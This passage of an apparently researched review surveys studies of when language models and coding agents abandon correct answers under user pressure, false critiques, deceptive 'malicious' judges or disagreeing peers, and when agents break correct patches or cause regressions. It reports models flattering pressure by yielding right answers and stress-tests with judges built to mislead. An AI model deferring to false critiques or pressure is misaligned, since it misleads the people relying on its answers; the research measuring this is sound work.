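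Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. On fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure lowered its harm rate by 32.9 points. However, the model also became less likely to use a reference note to correct a wrong answer, and that rate fell by 53.7 points. Training on both skills lowered the harm rate by 26.4 points and slightly improved the response to evidence.

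The trade-off did not appear everywhere. On questions about lesser-known people and things, training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure improved both skills. Training Qwen3-8B the same way raised the harm rate on all four question sets. Training on both skills together improved both in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

Yielding to pressure and accepting evidence seem to use many of the same parts of the model. On one set of questions, Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons most involved in each, and between 32 and 45 were the same. They tried steering each behaviour with a vector after removing the part it shared with the other behaviour's vector. This raised the number of settings that improved the response to evidence without increasing harmful flips from 5 to only 10 out of 36.

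The reference notes in these tests always supported the correct answer, but real evidence is less reliable. In another of Tran's experiments, the user's message included one sentence retrieved from documents about the question. When that sentence contained the correct answer, the models corrected 67–76% of the answers that had stayed wrong when they were asked to answer again. When it didn't, they corrected at most 12%, and 22–70% of previously right answers became wrong, depending on the model.

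## Wrong critiques from other models

Developers often have a second model review an agent's draft. The reviewer can offer its own solution, a critique or information the agent lacked, but any of these can be wrong. A correct answer usually becomes wrong only when the reviewer mistakenly objects to it and the agent defers to the reviewer.

Suppose a critic wrongly rejects a share f of right answers, and the agent then abandons a share d of those. If the agent keeps every answer that the critic approves, the harm rate is:

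h = f × d

If a critic wrongly rejects 20% of right answers and the agent changes its answer in half of those cases, the harm rate is 10%. A false alarm does no harm until an agent acts on it, so Reitich scores critics that give only a verdict separately from steps that change an answer.

### Worked solutions from another model

Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral solve the same 500 arithmetic problems. Each model then solved them again with the other's worked solution in the prompt:

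| Model answering | Solution shown | Right at first | Broken (h) | Fixed (r) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral's | 419 (83.8%) | 114 (27.2%) | 32 (39.5%) | 67.4% |
| Mistral | Llama 3.2's | 173 (34.6%) | 10 (5.8%) | 263 (80.4%) | 85.2% |

Mistral got only 34.6% of the problems right by itself, so most of the solutions it supplied were presumably wrong. Llama 3.2 followed enough of them to lose 16.4 points of accuracy, but it did not copy them all, because that would have lowered its accuracy to about 35%.

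Mistral gained 50.6 points in the other direction but ended only 1.4 points above Llama 3.2 alone. A developer could have had nearly the same result by using only Llama 3.2.

Llama 3.2 scored 84.9% alone and 64.9% when shown Mistral's solutions, averaged over the three possible choices of test batch. Rates that Reitich measured on two batches of problems predicted a loss on the third at all five levels of difficulty, so a trial run would have shown that Llama 3.2 was better off without Mistral's solutions.

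The same thing happened with code. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 tasks based on MBPP, and 357 passed their tests. When Reitich asked it to revise those 357 programs on its own, it broke 28 of them (7.8%). When the prompt also included material that Mistral had generated, it broke 100 (28.0%). Of these, 83 broke only with Mistral's material, while 11 others broke only without it. The experiment left out the 603 programs that had failed their tests, so it measures only how often revision breaks working programs. Mistral's material would have had to help fix at least 100 of the failed programs to offset the 100 that broke.

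A second model can also make mistakes when it only has to choose between answers. Qwen 2.5 picked one of four Llama 3.2 answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems. It picked the original answer 79% of the time when that answer came first, but only 28% of the time when Reitich shuffled the list. The estimated harm rate rose from 1.7% to 8.4%, because much of the apparent protection for right answers had come from being listed first.

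### Judges that always object

In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) measured how readily agents give in to judges designed to reject correct answers. A "hypercritical" judge rejected every answer, and a "malicious" judge rejected only the correct ones. Every correct answer therefore received a false alarm (f = 1), so the harm rate equals d. The agents were told to assess the feedback critically and to revise only when warranted.

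GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions of ARC fell from 96.5% to 76.0% after a bare objection, and to 54.6% when the hypercritical judge invented studies and statistics to support its objection. The table gives the harm and recovery rates for invented evidence on ARC and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The harm rates come from the malicious judge, whose feedback could only lower accuracy, and the recovery rates come from the hypercritical one.

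| Model | ARC: harm rate | ARC: recovery rate | GPQA: harm rate | GPQA: recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% | 49% | 55% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30% | 39% | 66% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 58% | 58% | 31% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 33% | 27% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 3% | 34% | 15% | 32% |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, kept far more of their right answers. They were still vulnerable on the harder questions, and false critiques written in a more conversational style raised o4-mini's harm rate on GPQA to 21%. All five models date from April 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may resist false critiques better.

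Ordinary critics raise fewer false alarms, but even a few can lower a strong agent's accuracy. If a critic wrongly rejected 10% of GPT-4o's right answers on ARC, with arguments as persuasive as the invented ones, GPT-4o's accuracy would fall by about 4.4 points. Only 3.5% of its original answers were wrong, so fixing all of them would not make up the loss.

A more capable critic can do more damage when it is wrong. Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy on ARC fell from 95.3% to 68.0% when a copy of the model acted as the hypercritical judge, and to 60.4% when GPT-4.1 did. Both judges had to object every time, so this comparison leaves out the main advantage of a better critic, which is that it should object to fewer correct answers.

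Critiques that cited real web pages reduced accuracy the most, by more than 50% for most of the models, though not for o4-mini. However, Ming and colleagues kept only questions for which a search agent had found support for a different answer in three separate attempts. Some of those questions may have had more than one defensible answer, so the result probably overstates the drop in accuracy for ordinary questions.

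A wrong hint can mislead an agent even when it has the right evidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), the model Nemotron had complete evidence for each question, but when a confident wrong hint was added, it lost 102 right answers and gained 18.

When every answer drew an objection over four rounds, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 often alternated between right and wrong answers. The two-state model predicts this for GPT-4o because its r and h on ARC add up to slightly more than 1.

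### Several peers who disagree

In multi-agent systems, a model may see several other answers at once. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them messages from six simulated peers. Each message named an option without giving a reason.

Qu and colleagues concluded that models are easier to mislead than to correct. When six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, but when six peers agreed on the right answer, the models fixed only 51.5% of their wrong ones. Both rates were lower, at 15.6% and 32.7%, when three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

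The mixed panel makes this difference look larger than it is, because half of its members already supported the right answer. The gap between the two unanimous panels is 11 points. This gap varies by model. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%). Gemma-2-9B rarely followed them, abandoning 18.4% of its right answers and fixing 5.0% of its wrong ones. The questions a model first gets wrong are harder for it on average, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

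Labelling one peer as a team leader or research director had a smaller effect. In the mixed panel, it raised the harm rate from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly lowered the recovery rate.

### Why harmful revisions are hard to filter out

Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, argues that filtering out agents' harmful revisions is as hard as knowing which of their original answers were right. A revision is harmful exactly when it replaces a right answer, so a filter that could identify harmful revisions could also identify right first answers.

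In one of Hu's examples, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. Three peers chose the reverse, and the model switched to their answer. To block that revision, a filter would have to recognise that the first answer was correct.

Hu measured how well signals such as a model's stated confidence and the probabilities it gave its answers separated right first answers from wrong ones. The best signal for each combination of model and question set had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect. The separation did not steadily improve with model size. To block about 95% of harmful revisions, a filter based on confidence also had to block most of the beneficial ones. A classifier that read the model's written reasons for revising did no better than chance. When Hu steered the model's internal activity, harmful and beneficial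 revisions rose and fell together over the useful range, much as Lee found with pushback.

An imperfect filter can still raise accuracy if enough of the revisions are harmful. The limit also applies only to information the system already has. The peers in Hu's study gave no arguments or evidence, but a real critic might point to a failed test or a source the agent can check.

Groups of agents have the same weakness. Hu had groups answer TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and let them revise repeatedly after seeing each other's answers. Groups that began mostly right reached a right consensus 71–100% of the time, depending on the run, while groups that began mostly wrong did so 0–32% of the time. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 did not help. Groups of different models scored 60–66%, while their best member scored 71–77%. A unanimous wrong panel caused about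 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one, so avoiding false unanimity helped.

### Replacing one wrong answer with another

Hu counts every change to a wrong answer as beneficial, but the new answer may be wrong too. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found in *Detection Without Correction* that this is common. They studied debates in which three agents revised their answers over five rounds, as well as single models reviewing their own work. They counted every changed answer as a detected problem, although a change can also come from chance or formatting.

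The share of these cases in which the new answer was wrong ranged from 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPQA to 94% for the very small Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K. Models changed their answers during debate between 1.3% of the time, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems, and 21%, for GPT-4.1 on AIME, a mathematics competition.

Most of these failed corrections replaced one wrong answer with another. Nilayam and colleagues report that under 2% of all changes started from a right answer. Changes between wrong answers waste effort but don't lower accuracy, so debate can help even when most changes fail. GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME rose from 36.7% to 45.2%, although 84% of its changes led to a wrong answer.

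The results for Llama-3.2-1B are harder to explain. Its accuracy fell from 42% to 33% after debate, although about 6% of its changes produced a right answer. If under 2% of its changes had replaced a right answer, in line with the overall figure, its accuracy should have risen. Unreadable answers may account for the difference, because the researchers left them out when counting changes. Otherwise, this model must have abandoned right answers at a higher rate than the overall figure.

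### Rejecting good advice

Agents can also fail by ignoring a critic that is right. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer to write feedback, and a filter removed that answer from the feedback. The models improved quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off. On AIME, even the best models stayed 15–25% below what they could have reached by using all the feedback.

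Jiang and colleagues had another model classify why Claude 3.7 Sonnet still failed on some questions. The classifier attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was sound but Claude did not use it correctly. This category includes failures to carry out a correction as well as failures to accept it. For example, no model scored above 20% on multiplication under an unfamiliar set of rules, where a model may understand a correction but be unable to do the calculation. The models' initial confidence did not predict which errors would persist.

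Detailed feedback worked better than a bare verdict. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME when the feedback included explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The experiment never challenged a correct answer, so it does not show how much harm equally detailed but mistaken feedback would do.

*Seq@K* (2026) scored responses against several criteria and found that some revisions addressed all the feedback but failed a criterion that the previous version had met. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small agents sometimes disregard feedback instead, repeating a tool call that they have just seen fail.

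*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) measured two kinds of error in ten models: abandoning a correct answer and keeping a wrong one. A user suggested a wrong option when the model had answered correctly, and the correct option when it had not. Because the suggestions came from users, the results are only indirect evidence of how agents respond to critiques from other models.

| Model | Right answers abandoned after a wrong suggestion | Wrong answers fixed after a correct suggestion |
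|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 35.8% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 100% | 100% |

SmolLM3 accepted every suggestion, so its perfect recovery rate is not evidence that it can tell good advice from bad. GPT-4o-mini rejected most suggestions, good or bad, but about 62% of its right answers still failed under at least one of three kinds of pressure: a wrong suggestion, an expression of doubt or an appeal to authority. Wrong suggestions account for very little of that, so most of the failures came from the other two kinds, which did not name an option.

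### Training on each outcome separately

A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether the model corrected a wrong answer or kept a right one. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with a different reward for each of the four outcomes. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, changing a right answer to a wrong one lost 1, keeping a right answer earned 0.6, and staying wrong lost 0.1. During training, the model received opposing, neutral or supportive feedback at random, so the tone did not reveal whether its answer was right.

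These values encourage a model to keep its answer when it is unsure. Abandoning a right answer scores 1.6 points less than keeping it, while fixing a wrong one scores 1.1 points more than leaving it. Even if switching always fixed a wrong answer, it would raise the score on average only when the first answer had less than about a 41% chance of being right. If the reward depended only on the final answer, that threshold would be 50%.

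Xu and colleagues tested the method on chemistry, biology and earth science questions. The table gives averages for Qwen3.5-9B, with break-even accuracies calculated from those averages:

| Version | Fixed (% of all questions) | Broken (% of all questions) | Accuracy after feedback | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.8 | 2.7 | 45.4% | 46% |
| Reward for final answer only | 3.9 | 3.7 | 45.0% | 46% |
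| ReCrit without its final module | 8.1 | 1.7 | 53.0% | 81% |
| Full ReCrit | 13.5 | 4.6 | 55.6% | 72% |

Rewarding only the final answer increased recoveries and harmful flips by about the same amount. Using separate rewards, with extra weight on the response to feedback, nearly tripled recoveries and reduced harmful flips. This is good evidence that training can improve both at once. But the feedback contained no facts about the questions, so the experiment does not test whether a model can resist a detailed but false critique.

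The full system adds a module that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses a final answer. Adding this module raised accuracy further but pushed harmful flips above their level before training. Part of the gain may come from another attempt at the question rather than from better use of feedback. If the flip rates stayed the same for a more accurate model, the version without the module would do better once initial accuracy exceeded about 62%.

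## Coding agents that reach a correct patch and then break it

A coding agent can break its own correct patch even when no user or other model has objected to it. After its first edit to the source code, the agent usually runs tests, reads more files and sometimes edits again. This revision loop normally ends only when the agent decides it has finished.

The agent has to make that decision without seeing the benchmark's hidden tests. It can run the project's existing tests and write its own, but these can pass when the patch is wrong. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden tests failed in about 30% of runs where the agent's own tests had passed. Even when the agent had run the file or module that the hidden tests belong to, 28% of the patches were wrong, presumably because the agent's copy did not yet contain the new tests for the issue.

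### Testing every patch along the way

A benchmark score covers only the final patch, so it doesn't show whether an earlier one was correct. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved each agent's patch after every step and later ran the official tests on each distinct version. The agents never saw the results, so the tests did not affect what they did.

If F is the first step at which the patch passes and S is the last step of the run, then:

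termination lag = S − F

Dividing the lag by S, the total number of steps, gives the share of the run that came after the first correct patch. An agent that first produces a correct patch at step 30 and stops at step 48 has a lag of 18 steps, or 37.5% of the run.

The main experiments ran two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Laguna-XS.2, on the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, which cover nine programming languages. Cim and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on Verified, and Seed-OSS-36B on the harder tasks of SWE-bench Pro.

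The lag in the table is the median for solved runs. The other columns give shares of all runs that reached a correct patch at some point.

| Model and benchmark | First edit already correct | Lag (share of steps) | Stayed correct | Broke, then repaired | Ended broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 82% | 35% | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 66% | 37% | 82% | 10% | 8% |
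| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 70% | 60% | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48% | 54% | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 80% | 36% | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS, Pro | 38% | – | 79% | 17% | 4% |

In most settings, the agent's first edit to the source code was usually correct, but the run continued for many more steps. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct patch by step 9 and then took another 10 steps. This lag after a correct patch did not depend much on the software around the model. Qwen3-Coder's lag was 35% in OpenHands, which provides separate tools for reading and editing files, and 37% in mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line.

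Most of the extra steps did not change the source code. Agents spent 48–63% of them on verification, such as running tests, writing new ones and building the project, and another 15–29% on reading and searching files. Edits to the source made up only 2–6%, except for Seed-OSS at 19%. This helps explain why most correct patches stayed correct through so much extra work.

Agents that broke a correct patch usually repaired it. On Multilingual, Laguna broke 39% of its correct patches and repaired about four in five of those. Qwen3-Coder broke only 18% but repaired little more than half, so both models ended up losing 8% of their correct patches. Some of the temporary breaks were probably half-finished edits, because a two-step change can leave the code broken between steps.

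These losses had a modest effect on benchmark scores. Laguna solved 48.0% of the Multilingual tasks. If 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch later broke it, Laguna must have had a correct patch at some point on about 52% of tasks, so later edits lowered its score by about four percentage points. For Qwen3-Coder on Verified, the same calculation gives a loss of less than half a percentage point. Cim and colleagues ran each task only once, so small differences between settings may be noise.

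Larger models lose working fixes too. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma et al., 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 the harder task of finding and fixing as many bugs as possible in each of 100 projects, without issue reports. The researchers tested the patches every 20 actions. In 42 of the 400 runs, a later change undid at least one fix. These changes undid 93 fixes in total, but only 28 were still undone at the end. The agents submitted 444 working fixes, so the 28 they lost were about 6% of all the fixes that worked at some checkpoint.

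One bad edit may have caused several of those losses, because a fix counts only if the project's existing tests still pass. Only 19 runs ended with fewer working fixes than they had at their best checkpoint. These counts exclude any fixes that appeared and disappeared between two checkpoints.

### Failures that reached the right place

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs for signs that the agent had been close to a solution. They collected 16,758 runs from seven models, three agent frameworks and two benchmarks. For each run, they compared the files the agent opened, and the functions it read and changed, with those in the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers had accepted.

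They then examined failures on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, a framework that gives the model special tools for viewing and editing files. In 914 of 1,607 failed runs, the agent submitted a wrong patch even though it had found the right place, meaning it had changed at least half of the functions that the reference patch changes.

Kim and colleagues sorted these 914 failures with automatic rules. The largest category, at 39.7%, was "coherence collapse", in which the agent reaches the correct code and then abandons or breaks its progress. "Correct code" here mostly means the right location, so the 39.7% is not the share of agents that had a correct patch and lost it. The category combines two groups that provide very different evidence.

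The larger group, "confused thrashing", contains 266 failures (29.1%). In these, the agent edited the right file at least three times, and its edits had too little in common with the reference patch to fit another group. Kim and colleagues say these edits did not survive into the final patch, but their published rule only counts the edits. They did not test whether any of the edits worked.

In one example of thrashing, GPT-5 had to correct how Django interprets two-digit years in dates. It edited the relevant code twice without finding the right logic. Two more edits failed because the text it tried to replace was no longer there. It then submitted a change to an unrelated file. The agent made no lasting progress, but it never produced a correct patch that later edits could have broken.

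The smaller group, "near-correct corrupted", contains 97 failures (10.6%). In each, the agent's edits during the run included more than half of the lines that the reference patch deletes and more than half of the tokens that it adds. A patch can meet both criteria and still be wrong, since one missing condition or misplaced line may make it fail.

Kim and colleagues therefore took each of the 97 edits at the point where it overlapped most with the reference patch and compared the two block by block. Five matched exactly apart from details such as whitespace, 25 nearly matched, 66 partly matched, and one was different. All five exact matches passed the official tests. The researchers also tried to test the 25 near matches, but errors in reconstructing the patches made the results unreliable.

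The study therefore proves that an agent destroyed a correct patch in five of the 914 failures, or in 30 if every near match was also correct. About 1,570 of the 3,500 SWE-agent runs on this benchmark succeeded, so agents would have lost between 0.3% and 1.9% of the correct patches they reached. This is around the low end of the 1–8% that Cim and colleagues measured. A lower figure is expected because comparison with a reference patch misses correct fixes that look different from it.

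Small changes to the researchers' thresholds also moved the broader category's share from 36% to 56%. A second author labelled 100 of the failures without seeing the rules' results and, using three broad categories, agreed with the rules on 90. In all ten disagreements, this author found coherence collapse in a failure that the rules had classified differently. So 39.7% is a reasonable rough estimate of how often agents lost coherence after finding the right place, but a poor estimate of how often they broke a working patch.

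Long runs do not seem to be the main reason that agents spoil near-correct patches. These cases made up about 10–11% of failures whether the runs were short or long, and the spoiling edit typically came six steps after the good one. Thrashing, by contrast, rose from 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest. Part of that rise comes from how thrashing is defined, since a longer run gives an agent more chances to make the required three edits.

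### A correct Django patch and a half-finished matplotlib one

One of the five proven cases comes from Django, which added a check that rejects text above a maximum length to its text fields, even when a field had no maximum. The reference patch makes Django add the check only if a maximum exists. At turn 34, the model Qwen3-32B made exactly this change, and the resulting patch passes the full set of tests.

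The agent edits files by quoting a passage and supplying a replacement. Fourteen steps after the correct edit, it attempted the same fix again but quoted a longer passage. The replacement left out the line that stored the field's collation (the rules for sorting and comparing text), which broke the code that sets up text fields. The patch the agent finally submitted contained only a script for reproducing the bug and no working change to Django.

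The other case comes from matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, which could not add a legend to a figure nested inside another figure. The reference patch replaces the class `Figure` with the more general `FigureBase` in the import line and in the line that checks what kind of object the legend belongs to. At turn 48, GPT-5 changed the import exactly as the reference patch does. At turn 70, it changed the check correctly too, but it also altered the next line to use `parent.figure` instead of `parent`, and that change made the tests fail.

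Kim and colleagues write that the import change alone would have been enough. This seems doubtful, because the check would still have referred to `Figure`, which the code no longer imported. The agent probably needed a second edit and got it slightly wrong. If so, stopping at turn 48 would have left an unfinished patch, unlike in the Django task, where stopping at turn 34 would have solved the task.

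### What stopping earlier would cost

Cim and colleagues start counting when a patch first passes the official tests. After that, more work can only lower the benchmark score, although it may still improve things the tests don't cover. An agent can't tell when its patch passes the official tests, but it can see when its own tests pass, and Yang and colleagues measured what would happen if it stopped then.

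One study replayed about 6,000 runs by eight open models and scored earlier patches with the hidden tests. For Qwen3.6-27B, the model it examined most, 66% of the cost of a SWE-agent run came after the model's tests first passed. Over 386 runs, the work after that point turned 24 wrong patches into right ones and 3 right patches into wrong ones. Stopping when the tests first passed would have saved 60% of the cost but lowered the share of tasks solved by 5.4 percentage points.

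The break-even formula roughly explains why continuing helped. The agent's tests passed in about 347 of those runs. If 30% of the patches were wrong at that point, as in the study overall, the later work had a recovery rate of about 23% and a harm rate of about 1%. Break-even accuracy would then be about 95%, far above the assumed 70%.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's later changes in mini-SWE-agent broke more patches than they repaired. Stopping at the first pass cut the cost by 19% and raised the share of tasks solved by 1.7 points, although a gain that small could be due to chance.

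Yang and colleagues also tested rules that wait until the agent's tests have passed several times on the same unchanged patch:

| Model and framework | Passes before stopping | Cost saved | Change in tasks solved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | 1 | 59.9% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | 2 | 54.2% | −2.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | 4 | 32–35% | −0.6 to 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent (386 later runs) | 2 | 22.8% | −1.0 |
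| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 1 | 19.0% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 2 | 13.5% | +0.9 |

In SWE-agent, waiting for four passes cut the cost by about a third with little or no loss. The two-pass rule in mini-SWE-agent also looks worthwhile, but a loss of more than two points remains possible given the data.

Three quantities determine how many solved tasks a stopping rule loses:

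loss = share of runs stopped × share of those whose patch would have changed later × net repairs per changed patch

In SWE-agent, the two-pass rule lost 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08, or 2.8 points. These factors are the share of runs the rule stopped, the share of stopped runs in which the model later changed its patch, and the net repairs per changed patch. In mini-SWE-agent, the same model's later changes were about as useful (0.07 net repairs per changed patch), but it made them in only 10% of stopped runs, so the rule lost only 0.3 points across all runs. A developer can measure the first two factors from ordinary runs, but measuring the third requires a reliable test of correctness. The third can also be negative, as it was for DeepSeek.

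Whether the extra work is worthwhile also depends on the value of a solved task. In SWE-agent, each additional task solved by waiting for one more pass cost as much as processing 0.8 to 8.4 million tokens of new input. That may be worth it if a developer would otherwise have to find and fix the faulty patch by hand.

Yang and colleagues originally overstated the harm from later work because their scoring missed changes the agent had staged (marked for saving) in the version-control system Git. Some finished patches therefore looked empty, as if the agent had destroyed its own work. On the 386 later mini-SWE-agent runs, going back to the last patch that had passed the agent's own tests appeared to gain 1.3 points, but the corrected gain was 0.3. Cim and colleagues built each patch by comparing the whole repository with its starting state, so their results should not have this problem.

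### Whether the agent can decide for itself

Asking the agent whether it had finished did not help. When Qwen3.6-27B's tests first passed, Yang and colleagues asked the model whether it would submit its patch. The answer was yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases. When the answer was no, 61–72% of the patches already passed the hidden tests. The rest were still wrong, so continuing was justified in some cases, but the model's answer did little to distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones.

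A fresh copy of the model did somewhat better when it was given only the issue, the patch and the test output. Stopping when this judge approved the patch saved 14.0% of the cost and lost 0.5 points. Waiting for two passes saved 20.8% on the same runs with the same loss. The judge was also too cautious, marking 160 of 272 already correct patches as needing more work.

Training the agent to stop worked better than asking it to. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on its own runs, cut off after the second pass on the same patch. Over six rounds of training with different random seeds, the models cost 30% less to run, and their solve rate was 1.2 percentage points lower on average, ranging from 3.1 points lower to 1.2 points higher. When the researchers cut the runs at random points instead, the trained agent stopped early and solved only 2.2% of tasks.

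Rules based on a passing test can't help agents whose runs seldom include one. Qwen3-Coder, Gemma-4 and GLM-4.7-Flash had a passing test in at most 6% of their runs, often because they checked their work with their own scripts instead of the project's tests. Counting a successful script as a pass was much riskier than counting only the project's tests. Qwen3.6-27B lost 8.7 points when it stopped at the first pass under this looser rule.

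These experiments covered only open models, with extended reasoning turned off where possible. More capable models may write better tests, which would make passing them a safer reason to stop. They may also be better at repairing patches that are still wrong, in which case stopping would leave more fixable patches unrepaired.

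## Repair rounds that break code which already worked

In a repair round, an agent edits code in response to outside feedback, such as a failed test or a bug report, unlike the agents in the previous section, which broke finished patches without any. The feedback usually concerns one fault, but the code the agent edits to fix it may also serve other features. If the agent changes a function to correct the result for one part of a program, another part that relied on the old result may stop working.

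Programmers look for this damage by running regression tests, which check behaviour that already worked, before and after a change. A test that passed before the change and fails afterwards reveals a regression. The tests don't detect damage to behaviour they don't cover.

Regressions also complicate the definition of a harmful flip. A program with one broken feature is already wrong as a whole, so a repair can't turn it from right to wrong. But a repair that fixes one feature and breaks two others still makes the program worse. The number of harmful flips a study finds therefore depends on whether it counts tests, repair steps or whole projects.

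### Twenty requests on the same code

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures regressions over long stretches of work. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, turns the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. Each request asks for a change that the project's developers once made. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests then check the new request and all earlier ones, but the agent never sees the results.

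A regression occurs when a test that passed on the code the agent received fails on the code it submits. If the developers later replaced a behaviour, the benchmark stops requiring the old version, so an agent isn't penalised for making a requested change.

Ten models attempted every chain eight times. Claude Opus 5.5 broke a passing test at some point in 22.9% of its attempts, the lowest share, and Kimi K3 did so in 42.8%, the highest. Each attempt covered 20 requests, and these shares include breaks that the agent later repaired. The rate per request was much lower. In the first attempts, agents caused regressions in 2.5% of graded requests (1,403 of 55,545), but these regressions affected 35% of the chains.

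When the agents broke working code, it was usually their own earlier work. In 731 chains, the first failure included a regression, and in 624 of these (85%) the regression broke a test from an earlier request in the chain. The nearest request whose test broke was typically three requests back. In 38.5% of all first failures, the new feature passed its own tests and only older behaviour broke, so testing only the new feature would have missed these failures.

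One example comes from Cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was for three decorators, which are labels placed above a function to change how the program treats it. Each decorator, used alone, had to register the function as a command, and GPT-5.6 implemented this correctly. Request 9 was to make the three decorators work together on one function, with no mention of using one alone.

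In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve. It found that the latest commit had added the decorators and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". That commit contained its own work on request 8. Its rewrite made the decorators work together, but two of them no longer registered a command when used alone. The test for request 9 passed, as did all 41 application tests the agent could run, but two of the 197 hidden tests of older behaviour failed. Five other models completed the same request on their first attempts.

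The 23–43% range shows how easily agents break older behaviour when they change shared code. It does not measure how often repair rounds break working code, because most of these regressions happened while agents were adding features. Without feedback, agents seldom fixed what they had broken, and only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain passed again later.

### What a correct rejection achieves

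Cuadron and Gupta then added an outside check. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one repair round before the next request. This raised the average share of chains that passed every test at the end from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across the ten models and was statistically significant for seven of them.

The repair rounds also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points and added between 47 and 294 model calls per chain. Cuadron and Gupta describe the repair round as "blind to the work it mends". More chains could still succeed despite these regressions, because the count includes temporary breaks and some of the damaged chains would have failed anyway.

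Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their failed requests after the bare message, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. In a separate experiment that kept one conversation for the whole chain, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 fixed about 30% of their mistakes after one bare rejection and 54–59% after up to eight. One message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three bare rejections.

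A successful repair also helped later work. In the single-conversation experiment, agents failed the next request 3–12% of the time after a successful repair and 23–31% of the time after an unsuccessful one. Part of that gap may exist because the repaired mistakes were in easier parts of the project.

Another way to limit damage is to discard failed edits before trying again. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) restored the original code after each failure but showed the agent its failed patch and the test output. With two attempts per task, the small model Qwen3.5-4B did worse this way than with two independent attempts, both before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. Only a version trained on such retries did better with the feedback. A failed patch can therefore mislead a model, at least one this small, even after its edits are gone.

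### What a false alarm costs

So far, every rejected submission had failed. To measure the harm from false alarms, Cuadron and Gupta also rejected correct submissions at random, at rates from 10% to 50%, while still rejecting every failed one. They tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on 100 chains, with one conversation per chain.

After a false alarm, about 98% of repair rounds left the work passing. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed chains by at most 2 percentage points. Rejecting half of them erased most of the gain from the outside check, but the agents still did no worse than with no check.

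When Aneesh and colleagues told their chemistry model that its answer was incorrect, it abandoned 22–32% of its right answers. Coding agents lost only about 2% of their correct work after a similar message, a much better result than in most of the question-and-answer experiments. This may be because they can rerun the code, find nothing wrong, and resubmit it unchanged. The coding models were also far more capable, and no experiment separates these explanations.

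Even a 2% harm rate adds up if false alarms are common. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes, 950 right and 50 wrong, and repairs 30% of the wrong ones when told about them, as GPT-5.6 did in the same single-conversation setup. With a perfect check, the agent makes 15 repairs. If the check also rejects 10% of the right changes, it raises 95 false alarms and the agent breaks about two of those changes. If it rejects half of the right changes, it raises 475 false alarms and the agent breaks between nine and ten, which cancels nearly two-thirds of the repairs.

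This rough calculation agrees with the measured results and shows why developers should not reject everything. With r = 0.30 and h = 0.02, break-even accuracy is about 94%. Out of 1,000 changes, an agent that is right 95% of the time would break 19 and repair 15.

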